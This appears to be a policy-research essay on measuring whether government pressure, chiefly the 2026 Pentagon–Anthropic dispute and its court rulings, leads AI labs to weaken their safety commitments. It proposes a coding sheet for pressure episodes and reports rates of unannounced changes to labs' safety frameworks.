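# Measuring whether political pressure makes AI labs weaken or drop safety commitments

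## AI labs' safety commitments and the 2026 dispute that put them under pressure

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, publish safety commitments, which are promises to take or avoid certain actions. A lab may promise to test each new model for dangerous capabilities, or to keep its models out of certain weapons. The labs wrote most of these promises themselves and can rewrite them. Since 2025, governments have threatened, punished and courted labs over what the promises allow. It is hard to tell whether this pressure causes labs to weaken their commitments, because labs revise them for many reasons and do not always announce the changes. A lab may also respond to a threat by never making a promise it would otherwise have made.

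The best-documented case so far is a dispute between Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The dispute began over contract language, but labs also set limits outside their contracts.

### Where a lab states its limits

A lab makes its broadest promises in its safety framework, a standing document on how it will evaluate and limit catastrophic risks from its models. The framework covers the lab's own conduct, and the lab can replace it without any customer's agreement. Anthropic replaced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. At about the same time, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported that the company had dropped a core safety commitment.

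A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. Developers make the list legally binding by writing it into their terms of service or model licences, and they can restrict or ban an account that breaks it. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 distinct prohibited uses, 69 of them in Anthropic's policy and 46 in OpenAI's. The counts differ so much because developers alone decide what to prohibit. The EU's AI Act requires them to disclose their policies but prescribes no particular restriction. China goes further, with official guidance that lists 31 risks developers must prohibit.

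Large customers often negotiate their own terms. A contract is in principle the firmest of these documents, because neither side can change it alone while it runs. It is also the hardest to study, because outsiders rarely see it, and Klyman could not establish how far such agreements alter the published policies. Anthropic's terms with the US military became public through a lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy for military users was looser than the commercial one and allowed uses including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the military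 used the model. OpenAI's later contract with the Pentagon has a similar weakness. Duffy pointed out in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the company can ultimately enforce it only by withdrawing.

### The dispute, July 2025 to March 2026

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). Anthropic's award was a two-year agreement to build prototypes. In its own announcement, Anthropic cited its "strict usage policies" as one reason Claude was suited to national security work. The Pentagon did not then treat the two prohibitions as a security problem, and it had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

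That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human in the loop. Starting in December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, exchanged draft language by email.

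On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand on Anthropic a general rule by ordering an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's contracts for AI services. Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* gives the deadline as 180 days. By mid-February the press was covering the dispute. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who described the two bans as "hard limits". A senior defence official told Axios, in a remark that Duffy reproduces, that the department would make sure Anthropic paid a price.

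Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then warned that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies unless it accepted "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he said, the department might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies in support of national defence.

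Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he gave a different reason for each ban. He defended the surveillance ban on principle, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. His case for the weapons ban was mainly technical. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to power them. He also called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

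At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, also in a post, and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

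In a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and that it had grown hostile through the press. Hegseth signed the written supply chain risk determination on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here." Both sides made the notice public on 5 March, Amodei in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) and the Pentagon in a statement reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). Anthropic filed two legal challenges on 9 March, as Hickey (2026) reported in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The two courts have since reached opposite rulings.

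### What a supply-chain risk designation does

A supply-chain risk designation lets the department exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive information systems, and from subcontracts under other firms. The department designated Anthropic twice, under separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, because its definition, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Under either law, the official in charge must find in writing that the step is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably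 available.

Press accounts, such as Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), compared the label to US action against the Chinese company Huawei. According to Duffy, the government had never publicly designated any company under the 2010 law and had publicly used the 2018 law once, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties.

Hegseth's post announced a much larger penalty than the 2010 law allows. The California court noted that the law does not give the secretary power over other agencies' purchases or let him make every defence contractor drop a supplier. Amodei read the formal letter as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. Government lawyers later conceded in court that contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply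 Chain Risk "Designation"*. But for several days other labs had only the posts to go by, so a lab deciding that week how much to risk would have weighed the announced penalty.

More than a hundred business customers immediately contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and Lockheed Martin said it would look to other suppliers. Anthropic told the court that, if the full measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. However, O'Brien and Toropin reported that, according to the company, Claude gained more than a million new users a day in the week after the announcement.

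### The predicted chilling effect

Commentators soon warned that other labs would soften their rules to avoid the same treatment. Nada Sanders, a professor of supply chain management, said in Northeastern University's *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say* that companies "may hesitate to develop safety or ethical guardrails" if these could cost them government business. Usama Fayyad, a colleague at the university, thought the government was signalling to other AI companies not to cross it. *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, concluded that safety constraints "are negotiable under sufficient pressure".

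Much of the other talk of a chill concerned effects other than weaker safety commitments. Rosen feared that partnerships between industry and the military would suffer if firms avoided defence work altogether, but a lab that did so might keep all its safety rules. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, spoke of a chill on innovation. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of AI companies warned of a chill on "professional debate" about the technology's risks, while trade associations said their members feared similar penalties without any prior findings or process. These were predictions, and several of the people making them were also arguing for one side of a lawsuit. Neither Sanders nor the R Street Institute named a lab, a document or a date that could be used to check the forecast.

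There were also reasons to doubt that the dispute would lead other labs to weaken their commitments. Usage restrictions are common in technology contracts, and a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) made this point, though it also criticised Hegseth's threats. The Pentagon said it wanted to use the technology for all lawful purposes and would not let a vendor into the chain of command. A rival lab could conclude that one customer wanted different terms, and leave its rules for everyone else unchanged. Labs also faced opposing pressure from their own staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter urging their executives to hold out, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), and Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms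 Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported similar appeals from workers at Amazon and Microsoft.

### What would count as evidence

If the prediction was right, labs that sell to the Pentagon should have loosened their rules after late February 2026 on the subjects where the government had pushed: surveillance, weapons, and a lab's right to refuse a lawful use. Their rules on spam or medical advice should not have loosened in the same way. Labs with a lot to lose from angering the government should have loosened their rules more than labs with little to lose. New military contracts should include the "any lawful use" clause without exceptions, and new commitments on the disputed subjects should have become rare.

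If political pressure did not make labs weaken their commitments, labs should have kept revising them at roughly the same pace and in the same direction as before, with no new difference between labs that depend on the government and labs that do not. A few labs might even have tightened their rules, because their employees were asking for it and Anthropic's refusal had attracted many customers.

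Published documents will not always show whether political pressure weakened a lab's commitments. Anthropic's largest known concession, its agreement to drop most of its restrictions for the military, came in private negotiation, months before Hegseth threatened a designation. A researcher who compared only public usage policies, or only looked at changes from 24 February onward, would miss it. A change from that date onward also doesn't prove much by itself. Anthropic released its new RSP on the day of the ultimatum, but Hegseth's demand concerned the terms of use for one customer.

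Most labs also had little on these subjects to weaken. Of the 30 policies that Klyman coded in 2024, only seven explicitly prohibited surveillance and only seven explicitly prohibited weapons. Where a policy had no such clause, the effect that Sanders described would be that the lab did not add one. Comparing policies before and after March 2026 would not distinguish a lab that planned to ban domestic surveillance that month and then shelved the idea from a lab that had never considered it.

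## What counts as political pressure

Governments routinely influence AI labs, mostly by ordinary means such as arguing with executives, negotiating procurement terms, and passing laws. If researchers counted all of this as political pressure, they would find it behind every revision a lab made. Limiting the definition to illegal threats would mean waiting for courts to decide which threats were illegal, and two courts have disagreed in the Anthropic dispute.

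Political pressure here means a government's use of threats, penalties or conditional rewards to change what a lab commits to. Some consequence must depend on how the lab responds. Pressure is coercive when the government leads the lab to expect that keeping a commitment will leave it worse off than if the government had never raised the matter. Offering a new contract in exchange for a looser public policy is pressure but not coercion, because a lab that declines is no worse off than before the offer.

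### Persuasion, bargaining and regulation

An official persuades by giving reasons or simply asking, without attaching consequences to the answer. During the negotiations over Claude, Emil Michael emailed Anthropic asking it to trust the department and its principle of "all lawful use cases". Taken alone, that email was persuasion, but the request became more than that when Hegseth attached a penalty and a deadline to it.

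Bargaining is harder to separate from political pressure, because a customer also attaches a consequence to its demand. Bargaining becomes pressure when the consequence reaches beyond the deal itself. A useful test is whether a large private buyer could have done the same thing. A bank that disliked Anthropic's terms could refuse to sign and go to a competitor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department make that switch. Had the department accepted, Anthropic would have lost a large contract through ordinary bargaining. But no bank could forbid other companies to deal with Anthropic, or compel it to supply a product it did not want to sell.

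A government agency also applies pressure, even without a threat, when it offers a contract only if the lab rewrites its rules for everyone. A buyer that wants different terms only for itself is bargaining rather than applying pressure.

The test doesn't account well for the government's size. Any customer may refuse to buy, but no private customer speaks for dozens of separate organisations. After Trump's order of 27 February, the federal personnel office blocked Claude, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it, and the director of the housing finance agency announced that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. None of these agencies had been involved in the dispute over weapons and surveillance. When a lab's dispute with one agency leads other agencies to stop using its products, a researcher should code that as pressure.

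General regulation requires labs to comply whether or not they agree with it, and they face penalties if they don't. Researchers need to record it separately from political pressure, since a new law can change a lab's documents just as a threat can. Regulation starts to become pressure when an official uses discretion over enforcement to obtain something the rule does not require. American courts have dealt with that situation for decades.

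### The line that US courts draw

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books. It wrote to a distributor, listed titles it thought unfit for young readers, thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and reminded it that the commission could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what the distributor had done in response. The distributor pulled the books. The Court treated the letters as censorship because it judged them by how they worked, not by what the commission called them.

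In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, was unlawful coercion. The test was whether a reasonable listener would have understood Vullo, in context, to be threatening official action in order to suppress speech. The Court applied four factors that lower courts had used, none of which is decisive alone: the official's wording and tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences.

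These criteria make a decent first checklist for coders. At the meeting of 24 February 2026, Hegseth specified the consequences and the hour they would take effect. He had real power over Anthropic, and Amodei publicly described Hegseth's statements as threats. Only the tone might mislead a coder, because Hegseth also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities".

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is to establish that political pressure changed a company's decision. Officials had urged social media platforms to take down posts about Covid-19 and elections, and two states and five users sued. The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they could not trace particular removals to particular officials. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts, and some had begun doing so before the officials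 contacted them. Similarly, a lab that loosens its usage policy after a threat may have had its own reasons, and may have started the revision before the threat.

### Where a researcher should depart from the courts

A court in a retaliation case asks whether a company's speech caused the government to penalize it. A researcher studying safety commitments needs to know whether a penalty, or the fear of one, caused a lab to change what it promised. These questions need different evidence, and a court's finding on retaliation does not establish whether pressure changed the lab's commitments.

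The definition of political pressure should not depend on whether the pressure is lawful. A lawful exclusion can frighten a lab's executives as much as an unlawful one. Rivals also could not wait to find out how much of Hegseth's announced ban was lawful. Coders should record what the official threatened and note separately what authority he actually had.

Courts also presume effects that a researcher has to measure. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin asked whether the government's measures would "chill a person of ordinary firmness". The government did not dispute that they would, but its lawyers pointed out that Anthropic "continues to speak freely". These positions are compatible because the legal standard concerns a hypothetical person rather than Anthropic's actual behavior.

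Finally, courts concentrate on the company in front of them. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. A study of deterrence also has to consider what OpenAI, Google and xAI concluded from what happened to Anthropic.

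### Two courts, one dispute

Both courts applied much the same test for retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took a seriously harmful action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Both courts accepted the first two points but disagreed on the third.

In the ruling of 27 August 2026, Lin started with what the officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic in a post of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and he and Trump had both written that the company had tried to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private emails had been courteous and Amodei had offered an orderly handover. Michael complained in his memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, of the company's increasing hostility "through the press". He also complained of the restrictive contract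 terms, which supports the government's case, but Lin concluded that the publicity was the main reason for the designation.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin found that it had not. The department had worked under the usage restrictions for two years and praised the product. Nobody recorded any concern about supply-chain risk until the argument became public. Officials also kept negotiating while they punished the company. To Lin, this suggested that they could have accepted Anthropic's bargaining position and were punishing the company for arguing in public.

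Lin also gave weight to the breadth of the measures. US courts allow the government more latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that the government had gone well beyond those roles when it barred Anthropic from every agency and told military contractors to drop the company. "A public example, by definition, operates by deterring third-party behavior," she wrote, and she presumed that the audience was other AI companies and defence contractors. She left the department free to choose another vendor.

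Joel Thayer, whose policy institute supports the administration and who filed a brief for the department, thought she had underestimated the military's problem. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier creates real operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on.

The D.C. Circuit agreed with that view of the risk on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the majority that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. Lin had considered what seem to be the same incidents and given them little weight. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial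 model, and Anthropic helped fix the refusals. In the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had confirmed before the sanctions that the company did not object to the operation.

In a passage law professor Eugene Volokh published in Reason, Katsas argued from the order of events that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explained the designation. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet throughout 2024 and 2025 the department took no action against it and awarded it a contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only when the talks failed, and Hegseth announced the exclusion the day after Amodei's final refusal. Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post was "pungent", but pointed out that it described the episode as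 a case of "how not to do business" with the Pentagon and demanded full access for every lawful purpose.

Both judges identified a cause by looking for what had changed, but each treated as constant what the other treated as the cause. Katsas pointed to Anthropic's final refusal, since its advocacy had not changed for years. Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had not changed for two years and concluded that the cause was the public quarrel.

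The timing does not settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and the final refusal of the clause. Other evidence helps a little. Hegseth told Anthropic that it could avoid the designation by accepting the clause, and he did not ask it to stop talking to journalists, which supports Katsas's view. Lin relied on a filing in which government lawyers argued that Anthropic might tamper with future models whatever the contract said, which implies that signing would not have prevented the designation. But the lawyers wrote that months later, so it is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done if Amodei had signed. Her better evidence is the scale of the response, because a disagreement over weapons clauses does not explain why the housing finance agency had to give up Claude.

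The courts also reviewed different penalties. Lin reviewed the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the designation under the 2010 law. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's supply chain under the 2018 law. The refusal of the clause may well have led to the exclusion, and anger about the publicity to the other penalties.

For a study of commitments, the episode counts as political pressure on either account. The majority's version fits the definition especially closely, because in it the government penalised Anthropic for refusing to remove two prohibitions. Executives at other labs who believed Lin's version would learn to keep their restrictions but stop talking about them, while those who believed Katsas's would learn to give up the restrictions and could go on publishing essays about AI safety. A researcher who finds that labs fell silent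 but kept their contract terms should therefore not treat this as evidence that pressure had no effect.

### Henderson's dissent and events since the rulings

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she found that the 2018 law did not authorise the designation, and she did not reach the question of speech. She had signalled this view at the hearing in May, where she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and called the department's action "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. Katsas was more worried about what Anthropic might supply next, since AI would be "totally different" in three months.

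The judges disagreed about the meaning of ordinary verbs in the law, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system so as to "deny" or "disrupt" its use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange or control skilfully, and "deny" to mean decline to allow, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the court could consider what Anthropic does and ignore why. Henderson read the same list as a description of hostile actors who work by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply-chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En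 Banc*, also thought that the majority had relied too heavily on a dictionary, and that Congress's own statements described a different kind of threat.

Henderson's warning matters for measurement because, if the majority is right, the 2018 law could apply to every lab that sells to the department and intends to enforce its usage policy, no matter how politely it behaves. The legal risk of having such a policy therefore rose on 25 September for companies that had no part in the case.

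Neither ruling has ended the dispute. Lin's final judgment vacated the designation under the 2010 law but left the one under the 2018 law in place (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

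Congress had also begun to consider the question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) noted that a defence appropriations bill in July contained language that would stop the department from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

The threat changed as the courts ruled on it. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the part before it on 8 April, and the final rulings in August and September changed the odds of a penalty again. A lab that revised its policy in April therefore faced a different expected penalty from one that did so in October, and a single entry reading "Anthropic designated, March 2026" would not show this difference.

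### Demands written as general rules

Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum of 9 January 2026 did not name any lab. Its instruction appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". A standard term in one buyer's contracts looks like ordinary business under the test for bargaining, because a lab that dislikes the term can decline to sell.

Hegseth issued the rule while the department was negotiating with Anthropic over the same words. The rule made it harder for the department's negotiators to compromise, and it showed every other vendor what the department would ask of them. So it was partly a purchasing standard and partly a move in a dispute with one company. Coding it as only one of these would lose information, so it is better to record both the formal target (all vendors) and the lab that was resisting the term at the time.

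The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the civilian government, suspended Anthropic's models on its own AI platform on the day of Trump's order and said it "stands with the President". In March 2026 it then circulated a draft contract clause that would let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose and forbid the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

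That wording about refusals affects more than a usage policy. A lab can easily waive a contract clause for one customer. But refusals come partly from training, so a lab that sells the same model to everyone cannot simply switch them off for one agency. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are a small example, and under a clause like the GSA draft, such refusals could put the vendor in breach. A lab might then build a separate government model, as Anthropic had done for national security customers, or it might make the commercial model more permissive for everyone. Only changing the commercial model would weaken the lab's commitments to the public, possibly without any change to its published policies.

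Although a draft rule isn't binding, labs can learn from it what the government wants and adapt before it takes effect, even if it may never do so. Coders should therefore enter a proposed rule on the date when labs could first read it, mark it as a draft, and add later versions as new dates in the same episode.

### Pressure towards caution

The government has been asking for looser limits, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls (the rules on what technology may leave the country) to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare described the events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

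This was coercive, but it is hard to code as pressure toward stronger or weaker safety commitments. Taking a powerful model off the market is a cautious act, and some safety frameworks provide for it. But a lab can withdraw a model under orders without adopting a stricter commitment or changing an existing one. The target was also the company that the Pentagon had punished in March for being too restrictive. If Anthropic tightened its framework that summer, a researcher could not tell from the date alone whether it was reacting to Commerce, resisting the Pentagon, or doing neither.

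An executive order the same month called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. A request can still be coercive if the recipient knows what might follow a refusal, as the distributor did when the Rhode Island commission made its requests in *Bantam Books*, so neither case can be classed as persuasion without looking at the context. To code OpenAI's decision, a researcher would want to know whether the request came before or after 12 June, and whether anyone at the company mentioned Anthropic's experience when they discussed it.

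A joint commitment, such as the White House one of 29 September 2026, needs the same treatment. A lab's signature is a response to pressure if refusing would have lost it contracts, export licences or early access to officials, even if the promise makes the lab more careful. If the lab could have refused without losing anything, the signature is a voluntary promise, however prominent the occasion. Coders should not exclude cases of pressure just because the result seems welcome. A government that can push labs towards caution can later push them away from it, and labs may drop commitments they adopted to please the government once it loses interest.

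### A coding sheet for episodes

A coercive episode is a dated sequence of demand, threat and outcome directed at one or more labs. Coders can describe one with eight fields, but they need to fill them in before looking at any lab's revised documents, because a coder who already knows that a policy changed will be inclined to find a threat behind it.

- **Date.** Record when the target first learned of the demand and when other labs could have learned of it. These may be weeks apart.
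- **Actor.** Name the official and the office, since one government can press in two directions at once.
- **Demand.** Copy the wording where it is public, and name the commitment it concerns.
- **Threat.** State the consequence as the official described it, and say whether it reaches beyond the deal. "None stated" is a valid entry, and so is a conditional reward.
- **Target.** List the labs addressed, plus any lab that was resisting the demand at the time.
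- **Publicity.** Say what an outsider could have known on each date.
- **Direction.** Enter "weaken", "strengthen" or "unclear" for the named commitment, whatever the coder thinks of its merits.
- **Outcome.** Record what the target and the government did. Changes at other labs stay out of this field, because they are what the study is trying to explain.

| Field | Ultimatum to Anthropic | "Any lawful use" memorandum | Export controls on Anthropic |
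|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 February 2026 in private; specific threats public by 26 February | 9 January 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
| Actor | Hegseth; Trump for the government-wide order | Hegseth | Commerce Department |
| Demand | Accept "all lawful uses" and drop the bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services | Withdraw the two most advanced models |
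| Threat | Designation and loss of partners and other agencies, or compelled supply; reaches well beyond the deal | None stated; loss of department contracts implied | Legal force of export controls; reaches beyond any deal |
| Target | Anthropic | All AI vendors to the department; Anthropic then resisting | Anthropic |
| Publicity | General dispute in the press from January; penalty announced on social media | Written policy for all department contracts | Withdrawal visible to customers |
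| Direction | Weaken | Weaken | Unclear for written commitments; cautious for deployment |
| Outcome | Anthropic refused; designated 3 March; one designation vacated, the other upheld, rehearing sought | Anthropic refused; other vendors to be coded from their contracts, where public | Anthropic complied; models restored 1 July |

The January memorandum and the February ultimatum have separate columns because their targets and threats differed, but they are not independent events. Hegseth made the same demand in both, and he used the ultimatum to enforce the memorandum against the one vendor known to be resisting. Treating them as two tests of whether pressure works would count much of the same evidence twice.

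## What counts as a weakened commitment, and how unannounced changes are found

A study of political pressure needs a dated list of threats and a list of what each lab changed in its own documents, when it made each change, and whether it announced it. Simply reading a policy before and after a threat is not a reliable way to find the changes, because safety frameworks can run to dozens of pages, labs rename and reorder sections when they revise them, and a reader who expects to find a weakened commitment usually will.

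A better method is to break the policy into separate promises and compare them one at a time. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) used this method on the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers and measured how many of their changes the developers had disclosed.

### Turning a policy into data

The work starts with an archive of every version. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, built each developer's version list from its own pages and announcements and from Internet Archive captures. Zhu saved each file as published, with a plain-text copy, a note of its origin and a hash, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing even a comma changes the hash. Anyone can use it to confirm that a quoted passage comes from the archived file and to detect whether a lab has swapped one file for another under the same name.

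The coder then splits each version into commitments. A sentence counts if its grammatical subject is the company or a named role inside it, and its verb commits that subject to something, at any strength from "must" to "may". A present-tense statement of practice also counts, because in a policy document "we test every model" reads as a standing promise. Definitions, descriptions of risk and reports of past tests do not count.

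Next the coder looks for each commitment's successor in the newer version, meaning the passage that covers the same matter, even if the lab has moved or reworded it. There are six possible outcomes:

- **Retained:** the commitment binds as it did before.
- **Strengthened:** it binds the lab more.
- **Weakened:** it binds the lab less.
- **Removed:** it has no successor.
- **Relocated:** it survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations.
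- **Added:** it appears only in the newer version.

A change to a commitment is material only if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strongly the lab is bound, what the lab will disclose, or what must follow from a result. Rewording that changes none of these is not material. Zhu ranks "must", "will" and present-tense descriptions of practice as the strongest wording, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "could", and finally "recommend". Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is a material change, but dropping one introduced by "for example" is not, because that item is only an illustration.

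Two passages from Zhu's data show how this works.

| | Microsoft, February 2025 to February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2023 to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier text | "Every six months, we will have an explicit discussion" about improving the framework | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety procedures fall behind |
| Later text | The same discussion "at least every twelve months" | If required safeguards are not ready, "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" |
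| What changed | How often Microsoft must act | What Anthropic must do |
| Outcome | Weakened | Weakened |
| Company's own account | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | No mention |
| Visibility | Partially announced | Silent |

The Microsoft case is easy to code because the verb stayed the same and the interval doubled. Anthropic could dispute the coding of its passage by arguing that it had accepted no extra risk, since its later policy allowed interim measures only if they gave "the same level of assurance" as the full safeguards. The coder still records a weakening, because Anthropic had promised to stop and now promised to find a substitute that its own executives would approve. "Weakened" describes how tightly a promise binds the lab, so a weakened promise may still be the wiser policy.

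### The silent revision rate

Zhu's archive holds nine companion documents and 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, including files that a developer replaced without changing the version label. Only seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version, which gave 19 revisions. Zhu traced twelve of these, covering 710 commitment instances. For most of the other seven revisions, Anthropic had published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit.

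For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision (a changelog, announcement or redline) would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. If so, the change is announced. It is partially announced if the developer named the commitment, or a recognisable group of commitments, but did not say what happened to it. It is silent if the developer published an account that did not identify the change.

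If a revision contains M material changes, of which P are partially announced and S are silent, then:

strict silent revision rate = (S + P) / M

lenient silent revision rate = S / M

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Zhu coded 28 as announced, 31 as partially announced and 27 as silent. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 67% (58/86). The lenient rate, which includes only the silent ones, is 31% (27/86).

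| Revision, with date of newer version | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0, October 2024 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| xAI draft, February 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no account | no account |
| OpenAI Beta to 2, April 2025 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| xAI, August 2025 | 34 | 17 | 10 | 7 | no account | no account |
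| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, September 2025 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| xAI, December 2025 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | no account | no account |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version, February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2, April 2026 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
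| xAI, June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | no account | no account |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0, July 2026 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

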